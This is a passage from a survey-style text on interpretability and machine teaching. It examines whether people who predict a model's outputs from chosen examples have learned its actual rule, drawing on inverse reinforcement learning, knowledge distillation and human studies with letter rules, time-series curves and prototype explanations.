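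For longer tests, if there are no failures in *n* cases and *n* is above 30, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. A learner would need about 300 correct predictions in a row to get the limit below 1%. Hase and Bansal's participants, whose tests had 16 or 32 inputs, could not have come close to this individually. Even a score of 32 out of 32 is consistent with up to 9% disagreement.

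A learner who believes the rule is "A and B" would get 16 out of 16 about 12% of the time if the letters appear independently, and 85% of the time if C rarely appears without B.

Pooling many people's answers gives a more precise average, but the researcher still can't tell from it which rule any one person holds. A group average of 87.5% could mean that everyone believes "A and B", or that three quarters of the group know the right rule and the rest are guessing.

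An examiner's confidence after a perfect score should also depend on what they believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting all the available information into the prior when an event has not yet occurred in the data. Suppose an examiner thinks the learner is using either the right rule or "A and B", and finds the two equally likely. If the letters occur independently, 16 correct answers reduce the probability of "A and B" from 50% to about 11%. If C rarely occurs without B, they reduce it only to 46%.

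All of these limits hold only for inputs from the same source as the test. Three hundred correct predictions on pictures without a D give no information about how well the learner predicts on pictures with one, and testing three hundred more pictures without a D wouldn't change that.

### Grue and quaddition

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a more general form of this problem. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either first observed before some future time *t* and green, or not observed before *t* and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the first predicts that emeralds first observed after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

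Goodman argued that "grue" seems like a contrived word with a date hidden in it only because of the language we start from. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before *t*, green after) would have to define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen after", and would find our word contrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes the puzzle as one about which predicates to use for projection, which means carrying them over from observed cases to new ones. Goodman's solution was that we rightly prefer "green" because people have long used it to make successful predictions.

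That may explain why two people who see the same examples tend to generalise alike. It gives less reason to expect a person and a neural network to do so, because training is not guaranteed to lead a network to the categories that people have long used in speech.

Saul Kripke's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, uses arithmetic. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both rules. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke presented the sceptic's argument as a problem that Wittgenstein's work had raised for him, but did not endorse it.

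The sceptic asks what would make it true that the person meant one function and not the other, as well as how anyone could know. For the target model, we can answer this, at least for its behaviour, by running it on the new input. The question is harder for the learner, because someone who has only thought about A, B and C may have no view about D until they see a picture with a D. Their learned hypothesis is then incomplete, and the test itself may cause them to complete it.

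### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty in mathematical form. The task is to watch how an agent acts and work out its reward function, which gives it points for what it does in each situation. The agent follows a *policy*, which fixes how it acts in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the central difficulty "degeneracy": for any observed policy, many reward functions would make it the best one to follow. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward.

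*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three sources of ambiguity in inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. First, if every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, so this reward fits anything the agent might do. Second, rewards can be rescaled, which is harmless because multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which action is best. Third, two rewards that differ in more than scale sometimes both make the observed behaviour optimal.

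A delivery robot that always takes the covered walkway between two buildings instead of crossing the lawn may be rewarded for arriving quickly or for keeping the parcels dry. If the walkway is also the shorter route, both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so watching the robot there for another year won't show which one it gets. A single trip at a site where the lawn is quicker would show whether it is rewarded for speed or dry parcels.

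Some changes to a reward are much harder to notice. Suppose somebody adds five points whenever the robot enters the lobby and deducts five whenever it leaves. On any trip that starts and ends outside the lobby, the additions and deductions cancel out, so no route becomes better or worse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that changes of this type, known as potential shaping, always preserve the set of optimal policies. It also describes the usual response to the ambiguity: adding assumptions until only one reward fits the data. Ng and Russell did this too, preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Like a learner's prior, these assumptions produce a single answer, which may be wrong.

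Changing the environment works better. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier results showing that demonstrations in as few as two environments can be enough to determine the reward, provided the environments differ in the right way. They infer the reward instead of copying the expert's actions because a reward can in principle predict what the expert would do in a new environment, while a program that copies actions is tied to the environment where it learned them.

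### Networks that copy networks

In *knowledge distillation*, researchers train one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a small model that performs like a large one. The teacher corresponds to the target model and the student to the learner, although the student sees thousands of examples and usually also the teacher's probabilities for every category.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely student networks copied their teachers. In several experiments, they gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. The teacher in the handwritten digit experiment labelled only about 85% of the digits correctly, but after enough examples the student agreed with it on over 99% of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong. With CIFAR-100, a set of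 photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a student with relatively few examples to copy was more accurate than its teacher. A perfect copy would have made all the teacher's mistakes, so the student must have copied imperfectly. With more examples, the student matched its teacher more closely and became less accurate.

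Even these agreement figures partly reflect accuracy. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 75% accuracy and another with 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if the models are unrelated. They therefore compared each student with students of a different teacher, and found that the other teacher's students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own student did.

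*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) centres on such comparisons, using over 4,000 models trained for the study. On TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, the best students disagreed with their teacher on 15.1% of test images. Networks that started from the same weights but never saw the teacher's outputs disagreed with it on 15.3%, so the teacher's outputs contributed almost nothing to the match.

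The result changed when Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on distorted versions of the photographs, which made it fit its training data less closely. Its students then disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the independent networks. Agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on the images the teacher got wrong, far more than on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern because students inherit the teacher's errors. But those errors are the most useful thing to learn for someone trying to understand the teacher, because being good at the task doesn't reveal them. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study also got better at predicting the model's errors when they saw explanations.

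Results for language models are less consistent. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that distillation raised the average performance of small language models by up to 10%. On mathematical problems, however, students that agreed more with their teacher did not reliably perform better. The students' reasoning also often failed to match the teacher's, but this finding is weaker because Ramesh and colleagues measured the match with BLEU, which scores overlapping words, so a student that reasoned identically in different words would score badly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), by contrast, found that among students with the same architecture as their teacher, those that agreed with it more had larger gains in performance, though none agreed with it completely. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account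 for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's score alone should not be the default evidence that distillation has succeeded.

People and student networks seem to go wrong for different reasons. The person who believes "A and B" may have fitted every example they saw and then generalised badly. Stanton and colleagues considered this explanation for their students and mostly rejected it, because many of the students did not match the teacher even on the inputs they trained on. One student trained on heavily altered images matched the teacher on only 60% of them. A student that started close enough to the teacher's final weights reached nearly 100%, so a good copy existed but ordinary training failed to find it. The networks are therefore good evidence that a student can be accurate without matching its teacher, but weak evidence about why a person settles on the wrong rule.

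### Is good prediction enough?

One could argue that it doesn't matter whether a learner has the wrong rule, because the point of understanding a model is to know what it will do. If a learner predicts the model correctly 99% of the time, nothing more seems necessary.

This reply is right when two rules differ only in wording. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that finding the one true reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. Somebody who wants the robot's deliveries to continue as before, on the same site, doesn't need to know whether it earns points for speed or for dryness. The reply also holds for a learner whose rule is wrong somewhere, if they will only meet inputs like those in the test and no mistake is worse than another.

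The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the letters describe loan applicants, where A is a regular income, B is savings and C is a guarantor. An adviser who believes that the bank's model requires income and savings may be right about 99% of clients. The other 1% are all clients with an income, a guarantor and no savings, whom the adviser wrongly tells they will be refused. If they don't apply as a result, neither they nor the adviser will find out that the advice was wrong.

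Inputs also change. If half of the people without savings come to have a guarantor, the adviser's fidelity drops from 99% to 87.5%, even though the model and the adviser's rule stay the same.

A list of predictions doesn't answer every question people ask about a model. An inspector may want to know whether the bank's model takes guarantors into account at all. A learner who believes the rule is "A and B" will say no, and will be wrong however well they predict. So predicting familiar cases correctly is enough only if the learner will never have to do anything else, which seems true of some jobs but not of auditing.

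### Tests that separate rival rules

The quickest way to tell two rules apart is to test the learner on a case where they disagree. One picture with A and C but no B is more useful for telling "A and B" from the model's rule than hundreds of pictures without that combination. For the other two misunderstandings in the table, the examiner needs a picture with A alone to detect "A" and a picture with B and C to detect "at least two letters". The examiner is in effect using a teaching set as a test. Each wrong rule differs from the model's rule on only one combination, so a test needs at least three pictures to detect all of them.

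One answer per combination is too few, since a learner who guesses has a 50% chance of getting it right. With five different pictures that have A and C but no B, the chance of guessing all five correctly is about 3%.

To choose such cases, the examiner has to know which wrong rules to look for. Villin and colleagues deal with a version of this problem. Their program selects the environment in which an expert will demonstrate a task next, ideally the one that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Its early estimate of the reward is too poor for this, so it first goes through all the available environments in turn and starts selecting only once the estimate is good enough. In their experiments, this approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. An examiner of people could similarly start with a broad test and then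 concentrate on whatever the answers leave uncertain.

A test made up of hard cases can't also estimate everyday fidelity, because that depends on the mix of cases, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The learner who believes "A and B" would get 0% on such a test and might still be right about 99% of the pictures they normally see.

Counterfactual simulation is useful when the examiner has no particular rival rule in mind. The learner sees a picture with A, B and C, hears that the model's output was "yes", and predicts the output without B. Someone who believes the rule is "A and B" will expect "no", but the output is still "yes". Whether the test exposes this mistake depends on the starting picture. If the picture has A and B, the examiner can remove A, remove B or add C, and this learner predicts the result correctly all three times. Changing one letter exposes the mistake only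 if the starting picture has all three letters, just A or just C. Replacing B with C in the picture with A and B also works, but it changes two letters at once.

An examiner can also alter pictures to produce combinations that a normal test lacks. If C never appears without B in the available pictures, the examiner can make one where it does. But such tests can be harder in general. In experiments on single units inside networks, described in a later section, people's accuracy fell on altered images.

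The examiner can also ask the learner what they think the rule is. The learner may answer "A and B" within seconds, and this is the only one of the three methods that might reveal a rule the examiner had never considered. A correct answer may be worded differently from the examiner's rule. With three letters, for example, "(A and B) or (A and C)" and "A plus any other letter" both mean the same as "A and (B or C)". The examiner can avoid marking such answers wrong by writing out the "yes" or "no" that the stated rule gives for each of the eight combinations.

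People can't always state the rule they are using, and sometimes they state one rule and apply another. The examiner can check this by comparing the learner's answers with what the stated rule predicts for each test picture. If a learner says "A and B" but answers "yes" to every picture with A and C, they have probably understood the model better than they can explain it.

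## Experiments where the true rule is known

Experimenters who choose the rule themselves can check a learner's stated rule as well as the learner's predictions. They can also work out beforehand whether their examples are enough to identify the rule, which helps explain mistakes. Suppose the rule is "A and (B or C)" and a learner has seen "yes" for a picture with A and B, and "no" for pictures with A alone and B alone. If the learner concludes "A and B", the mistake comes from the examples, because none of them contained C. If the learner had also seen "yes" for a picture with A and C, the same conclusion would be a reasoning error. Experimenters can't make this distinction with a photograph classifier, because nobody knows its rule.

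### Letters in pictures

The group in Bergen and Valencia applied this design to explaining a neural network. A 2022 master's thesis at the University of Bergen gave a proof of concept, and the full study followed in 2023. The group trained a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, to answer "yes" or "no" to pictures of letters, some of them rotated or resized. The correct answer depended on a Boolean function of the letters present, meaning a rule built from "and", "or" and "not". The network receives only pixels, so the known rule is the one it was meant to learn, not necessarily the one it follows. If a rotated letter leads the network to answer wrongly, a learner with the right rule will fail to predict its output.

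To choose examples, the group assumed that people have a strong prior, which they represented with Karnaugh maps. These are grids, introduced in 1953, for finding short expressions for Boolean functions. Each cell stands for one combination of letters, and neighbouring cells differ in a single letter. The map for "A and (B or C)" looks like this:

| | Neither B nor C | B only | B and C | C only |
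|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | no | no | no | no |
| **With A** | no | yes | yes | yes |

To find a rule, the learner covers the "yes" cells with the largest possible rectangular blocks of one, two, four or eight cells. Two overlapping blocks are enough here, one for the cells with A and B and one for the cells with A and C, which gives the rule "(A and B) or (A and C)". Larger blocks have shorter descriptions, so the method tends to produce short rules. If the learner has seen only some of the combinations, the blocks can extend over the empty cells, which is how the learner generalises.

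The group measured an example's complexity by its number of letters. The next table applies this measure to the rule above, with a learner who always picks the shortest rule the map allows.

| Pictures shown | Letters in total | Learner's rule | Fidelity over the eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank: no | 0 | always "no" | 62.5% |
| AB: yes. B: no | 3 | "A" | 87.5% |
| AB: yes. A, B: no | 4 | "A and B" | 87.5% |
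| AB, AC: yes. A, B, C: no | 7 | "A and (B or C)" | 100% |

The third set has one more letter than the second but does not improve the learner's predictions, because the learner only replaces one wrong rule with another. Getting from 87.5% to 100% takes four more letters than the second set, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harder the extra pictures are for a person to take in. Other kinds of explanation involve a trade-off between fidelity and the complexity of the explanation itself, because a short rule is easy to follow but may match the model badly. Here the person forms the explanation, so the teacher can control only the complexity of the examples.

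In the human studies, people identified the function more successfully from examples chosen this way than from random ones. The abstract does not give the size of the difference. Pairwise comparisons of three groups of participants gave p-values of 0.030 (groups I and II), 0.001 (I and III) and 0.075 (II and III). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ. At the usual 5% threshold, group I differs significantly from both other groups. After a standard correction for three comparisons, only the difference between I and III remains significant.

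The studies also tested the effect of telling people which letters matter. There are two good reasons to expect a large effect. First, going from three letters to five increases the number of possible rules from 256 to more than four billion, but someone told which three of the five matter has only 256 to consider. Second, irrelevant letters can fit the answers by chance when the pictures are random. Suppose a learner sees five pictures, each containing a random half of ten irrelevant letters. If we treat the letters as independent, there is about a 48% chance that at least one of them appears in all of the "yes" pictures and none of the "no" pictures, or the reverse.

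Because each letter counts against an example, the best-scoring examples contain no irrelevant letters. This removes the coincidences, but the learner also never sees that an irrelevant letter makes no difference. The simulated learner prefers shorter rules, so it ignores a letter D that it has never seen. A person who doesn't share that preference has no evidence about whether D matters.

### Are short rules the easy ones?

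The best-known evidence that people prefer short rules comes from experiments the psychologist Jacob Feldman published in 2000. He found that a Boolean concept is harder to learn the longer its shortest formula is, counting each mention of a feature. "A and B" has a length of two and "A and (B or C)" a length of three. "An odd number of the letters A, B and C" has a length of ten, because no letter can be ignored in any case. On Feldman's account, people learn a concept by compressing the examples into a short description, and have to memorise cases when there isn't one.

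However, a formula's length depends on what the formula may contain. "At least two letters" needs five mentions using only "and", "or" and "not", but it is easy to say, and probably easy to apply, for anyone who can count. A teacher who relies on formula length would expect this rule to be harder than it is, and might not think to exclude it when teaching a different rule.

Cohen and Schneidman (2013) taught people to classify binary sequences by fixed rules, some of which depended on several positions at once. Performance varied widely between participants. Even when the rule was simple, participants relied on features that combined several positions, which a learner guided only by a preference for simple rules would not do. Models that learned by trial and error from a mixture of such features described individual participants well and predicted their later answers accurately. Cohen and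 Schneidman then used the models to tailor a teaching session to each person, and learning improved.

This suggests that a teacher can estimate a learner's prior instead of assuming one. But the estimate requires a record of that learner's answers, and someone who looks at five pictures to understand a model hasn't given any.

### Training a network to choose the examples

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) used neural networks as both teacher and student, and let the teacher learn its own strategy. Training two such networks together can produce a private code in which, say, a picture of a giraffe stands for "dog". The student then gets the right answer from examples that would confuse a person.

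To prevent this, Milli and colleagues trained the networks one after the other:

1. The student learned to guess concepts from random examples of them.
2. The researchers stopped training the student and trained the teacher to pick the examples that led this fixed student to the right concept.

In one task, the concept was a hidden rectangle. The student practised on ten random points inside each rectangle, and so learned to guess only rectangles that contained every point shown. The teacher could show two points and learned to place them close to opposite corners, much as people did in a similar game run by Shafto and colleagues. Keeping the student fixed while the teacher trains appears to be essential. When Milli and colleagues trained the student on random examples first but then trained both networks together, the teacher's choices were no easier to interpret than when both were trained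 together from the start.

Another task used figures that varied in size, colour, shape and whether they had a border. To teach "red", the teacher showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which share only their colour. Two red figures picked at random would differ in all three other properties only about one time in six.

According to OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk guessed the concept more often from the teacher's examples than from random ones, so a strategy learned by teaching a network can also work on people. Random examples are a weak baseline, though, because anyone teaching "red" could think to show two red things with nothing else in common, and Milli and colleagues chose tasks that have such an intuitive strategy. The method would be more valuable for concepts where no human teacher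 knows what to show, but it is less clear that a student network would learn those concepts as a person does.

### Predicting a robot's route

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed people demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and then asked them to predict what it would do in new situations. The researchers knew the robot's reward function, so they could calculate how much each demonstration revealed about it and estimate how hard each test would be.

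Suppose a delivery robot takes detours to avoid mud, but only up to a certain length. If it takes three extra steps to avoid a muddy square, the limit is at least three steps. If it later crosses mud instead of taking five extra steps, the limit is at most five. A learner who has seen both demonstrations can predict that the robot will take a detour of one extra step, but can't tell whether it would take a detour of four unless the teacher shows another demonstration. The two demonstrations narrow down the robot's limit in the same way that the refused and approved applicants narrow down the bank's cut-off.

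Lee and colleagues chose demonstrations partly for what they revealed and partly with techniques that human teachers use. Their difficulty measure matched people's scores and confidence well. Simple demonstrations that made patterns easy to see improved scores on difficult tests. Moving gradually from less to more informative demonstrations had no strong effect. The most informative demonstrations tended to take more effort to process, so a set of demonstrations that is optimal for a program may be too dense for a person, even if the person draws the same kind of inference.

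A follow-up, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), took into account what people already believed about the robot. It treated a demonstration as informative if the robot did something the learner would not have expected. Choosing demonstrations this way raised scores on difficult tests but lowered them on easy ones. Learners may have come to expect surprises everywhere because they saw less ordinary behaviour. The average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of test questions, as it did with the explanations in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

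### When a stated rule does harm

If the experimenters know the rule, they could tell people what it is. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* tested whether this helps, using simple two-player games. A program learned rules for good play, and the researchers turned these rules into explanations in words and pictures. Some people learned from examples alone, and others also received the explanations. Everyone then played from positions that had not come up in training.

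Some explanations helped and others did harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues explain the difference with a "cognitive window" that has two limits, one on the length of the rule and one on how many unfinished steps a person has to hold in mind while applying it.

Noughts and crosses shows why the second limit matters. A player can follow the rule "Complete a line of three" by glancing at the board. To follow "Make a move that threatens two lines at once", the player has to imagine a move and then check the lines that run through it. A rule for winning one turn later may be short to state, but the player has to imagine the move, the opponent's reply and the next move, and then check for a double threat on the imagined board. A player who tries to follow such a rule may give up a rough strategy that worked fairly well and get lost halfway through the better one.

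A good explanation may also depend on what people already know. A rule that uses the concept of a double threat is short and quick to apply for a player who knows the concept, but for other players the rule has to describe the details each time.

The result shows that a correct rule can leave people worse at the task, a problem that checking the rule against the model wouldn't reveal. It doesn't show that examples are generally safer than stated rules. Learners who build a rule from examples are unlikely to arrive at one they can't apply, but they may well arrive at the wrong one. The robot demonstrations suggest that overly complicated examples can also leave people worse at the task.

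### Daily curves, with no rule to check

All these rules fit into a sentence or a short formula. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024) wanted a test closer to practice, so in *XAI for Time Series Classification* they chose tasks whose answer they could not easily describe themselves. Each input was a curve of measurements over 24 hours. One network classified the electricity demand of Italian households as winter or summer. A second classified pedestrian counts at a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown as weekday or weekend, and a third did the same for the power drawn at an electric car charging station.

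The 65 volunteers were informatics students and researchers, divided at random into three groups. The first group saw six prototypes for each data set, three from each class. The second saw the same prototypes, each with a counterfactual, which was a real curve from the other class adapted in the regions that mattered most to the network. The third could also edit the curves point by point and watch the network's output and confidence change. Everyone then predicted the network's output for ten randomly chosen real curves per data set, without being able to look back at the prototypes.

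| Training | Household demand | Chinatown | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |
| *Network's own accuracy* | *98%* | *96%* | *57%* | |

The people who received the least information did best overall, so the extra tools brought no visible benefit. If all the answers were independent, a gap as large as the one between the first and last groups would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But each person answered up to 30 questions, so the answers are not independent and the evidence is weaker than that.

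The Chinatown scores are less impressive than they look, because five days in seven are weekdays. If the test days were spread evenly over the week, someone who always gave the weekday answer would score roughly 70%. The rule people reported most often was that, in this data set, a sharp dip at the beginning means one class and anything else means the other. Car charging was harder because the network was right only 57% of the time, so knowing the true answer would have helped little in predicting the network's output. The prototype group's score of 65.3% suggests that the examples taught people something about the network itself, although such a score could also arise if the network gave one answer much more often than the other.

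Håvardstun and colleagues offer several explanations for why the group that could edit curves did poorly. Its members spent about 16 minutes on the whole task, hardly longer than the others, so they may not have explored much. Or they may have dropped their rule of thumb after finding that it failed on some curves, even though it would have been right about most of the test. In that case, they scored lower because they understood the network better than people who kept the rule.

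With letters, the researchers could have settled this by comparing each person's rule with the network's, but with curves they had only the predictions. This is where results from toy rules carry over least well. A learner in a letter experiment knows that the rule depends on which letters are present and only has to work out how they combine. A learner looking at a curve must first come up with the features, such as "a sharp dip at the beginning", and the network may use a feature that people have no word for. The learner's prior is then no longer a preference among a few hundred rules that a teacher can list, and nobody can prove that six curves are enough.

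The more general findings are more likely to carry over because they don't depend on the rule having a short formula. These include the findings that a well-chosen pair of examples can rule out coincidences that random examples leave open, and that too much information at once can be harmful. Experiments with known rules are also a reasonable first test for any method of choosing examples, because a method that can't teach people "A and (B or C)" is unlikely to teach them what a network does with electricity curves.

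### Simpler curves

A teacher can simplify curves that contain too much detail. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) evaluates algorithms that keep a few of the original points and join them with straight lines. One of them, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, starts with a line from the first point to the last and finds the point farthest from it. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the algorithm keeps that point and repeats the procedure on the parts of the curve on either side of it. A slower algorithm finds the best trade-off between staying close to the original curve and using few segments.

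This brings back the trade-off of the letter study in another form. The complexity of a simplification is the share of points it keeps. Its *loyalty* is how often the network gives the simplified curve the same label as the original:

loyalty = (number of curves whose label stays the same) / (number of curves)

Over 28 data sets, the slower algorithm needed 12% of the points on average for a loyalty of 80%, and 22% for a loyalty of 95%. At 95%, the simplified Chinatown curves had about 7 segments and the Italian household curves about 13, out of a possible 23. People had also found Chinatown easier. This fits the idea that a network is easier to predict if a few features of the curve determine its output, though two data sets aren't enough to establish it.

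When loyalty is below 100%, the learner may see a simplified curve with a label that the network wouldn't give it. Suppose a teacher simplifies six prototypes at 90% loyalty and shows each with the original's label. If simplifying prototypes changes their class as often as it does for other curves, there is a 47% chance that the network would label at least one of the six simplified curves differently. The teacher can easily prevent this by running the network on each simplified prototype and replacing any that change class.

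Marti-Perez and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, in place of people to test the curves. They gave it four simplified prototypes from each of two classes and asked it to predict the network's output for 50 other simplified curves. Accuracy typically rose as the curves became more detailed, then fell as they approached full detail. Peak accuracy averaged 82% over eight data sets, with about 39% of the points kept.

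That average uses the best level of detail for each data set, chosen after the fact, so a teacher who had to choose the level in advance would probably do worse. The test curves were also simplified, so the learner did not have to find the relevant features in a full curve. The rise and fall is consistent with too little detail hiding the network's reasons and too much obscuring them, but a language model may have trouble following a detailed curve for different reasons than a person does. The researchers did not test whether people could learn from the simplified curves, even though they intended the curves mainly for human users.

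## Experiments on predicting trained classifiers

Nobody can write down the rule that a classifier trained on photographs or film reviews follows, so experimenters can only compare people's predictions with the classifier's outputs. Participants also already know a lot about dogs and films, which can raise or lower their scores regardless of what they learn from the examples.

### Prototypes and criticisms

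Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced MMD-critic, the method that picks both prototypes and criticisms. It needs a measure of how similar two cases are, which for photographs comes from a neural network's representations. It then scores each candidate set of prototypes:

score = 2 × (average similarity of the prototypes to all the data) − (average similarity of the prototypes to one another)

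The formula rewards prototypes that resemble many cases and penalises those that duplicate each other. In slides about the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) calls these parts "relevancy" and "redundancy".

Suppose a category has 100 photographs, 80 of dogs on grass and 20 of dogs in costumes. Two photographs of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and any other two have a similarity of 0. If we count each prototype's similarity to itself, two dogs on grass score 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and one dog of each kind scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The method therefore picks no dogs in costumes when it is limited to two prototypes. When allowed five, it picks four dogs on grass and one in a costume, the same proportions as in the data. It adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most. If the similarities meet certain conditions, this procedure reaches at least 63% of the best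 possible score.

To find criticisms, the method calculates for each remaining photograph *x*

*f*(*x*) = (average similarity of *x* to all the data) − (average similarity of *x* to the prototypes)

and looks for values far from zero. If the prototypes are two dogs on grass, *f* is 0.2 for a dog in a costume, which the prototypes miss, and −0.2 for another dog on grass, which they over-represent. The method ignores the sign but favours criticisms that differ from one another, so it would pick one of each. When Kim and colleagues ran it on two real dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

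They tried the method on four people (three, according to their talk slides). Each question showed six closely related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph to assign to one of them. Random guessing would be correct about 17% of the time.

| What participants saw of each group | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
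| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random photographs | 55% | 1.31 |
| A large set of photographs | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants who had far more photographs to look at took longest and did no better than those who had a few chosen at random. But these percentages come from only four people, who answered 18 scored questions each. If the questions were split equally among the conditions, each percentage is based on 18 answers, and the gain from criticisms is about two correct answers. In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, one reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. Another objected that the paper doesn't compare MMD-critic with any existing method for finding outliers.

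The pilot also didn't measure fidelity, because the correct answer was the animal's true group, not a classifier's output. Its results suggest that prototypes and criticisms can help people learn categories. In their talk slides, Kim and colleagues list using the method to evaluate machine-learning models as future work.

### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the outputs of two neural network classifiers. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 responses. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used census records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time.

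In the first round of the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations, then predicted the model's outputs on new inputs. They averaged 69.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for always giving the true label. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again.

There was no group without examples, and some of the 69.7% may come from participants knowing that the model was wrong on half of the test items, which a screening test checked that they understood. Someone who knows this can beat 50% by predicting that the model is wrong whenever a review looks confusing, without having learned anything from the examples.

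The study compared five kinds of explanation, one of them based on prototypes. The prototype method is itself a neural network, which gives class *c* the score

score of *c* = max over prototypes *p* of class *c* of exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *p*‖²)

where *g*(*x*) is the network's representation of the input. It chooses the class of the nearest prototype, from 40 prototypes per class for film reviews and 20 for census records. Participants saw the nearest prototype, the score of the predicted class and up to six feature scores, which marked the words or facts that mattered most for the match.

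| Test | Average before explanations | Change with prototypes | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 69.7% | −2.6 points | −12.2 to +7.0 | .566 |
| Counterfactual | 63.1% | +9.5 points | +1.0 to +18.1 | .032 |

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for an altered input while they could see the explanation of the original. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some found difficult. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input.

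The film review that began "Pretty much sucks" shows how a prototype can help. The nearest prototype also gave faint praise, to a film that "isn't a great movie" but is "a perfectly acceptable widget". The words "but" and "funny" were important according to the feature scores. The altered review kept both words, which correctly suggested that the output would stay positive. After people saw prototype or LIME explanations, five out of six answers were correct, compared with three out of six before.

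Another review praised "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The altered version replaced "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output became negative. The nearest prototype praised a first-time director's handling of a sappy screenplay, and the method marked no words as important. A reader could not tell why the network treated the two reviews as similar, or which change would make them dissimilar. Only seven of 13 answers were correct across all the explanation methods.

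The 9.5-point gain is promising but weak evidence. It is one of ten comparisons (five methods on two tests). If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below .05 would be about 40%. A standard correction for ten comparisons would require a *p*-value below .005. The feature scores may also have caused part of the gain.

This network classifies a review by finding the nearest prototype, so the explanation shows part of how it reached its output. An ordinary network doesn't make this comparison, so prototypes picked afterwards to explain it may be less informative.

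### Fake hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants learned to predict classifiers that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time. A simple linear model was right 88% of the time, and a model built on BERT, a language network, was right 90% of the time. The researchers made the learner's job easier by giving participants a test review after every two training reviews, so there was less to remember, and by letting them edit each review and watch the classifier's output and confidence change.

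Participants saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in a session of about 90 minutes. Given only the models' outputs and no explanations, they correctly predicted the linear model's output 53.1% of the time and the BERT model's 57.1%. Half the reviews in the data set were genuine, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. None of the explanation methods clearly improved these predictions.

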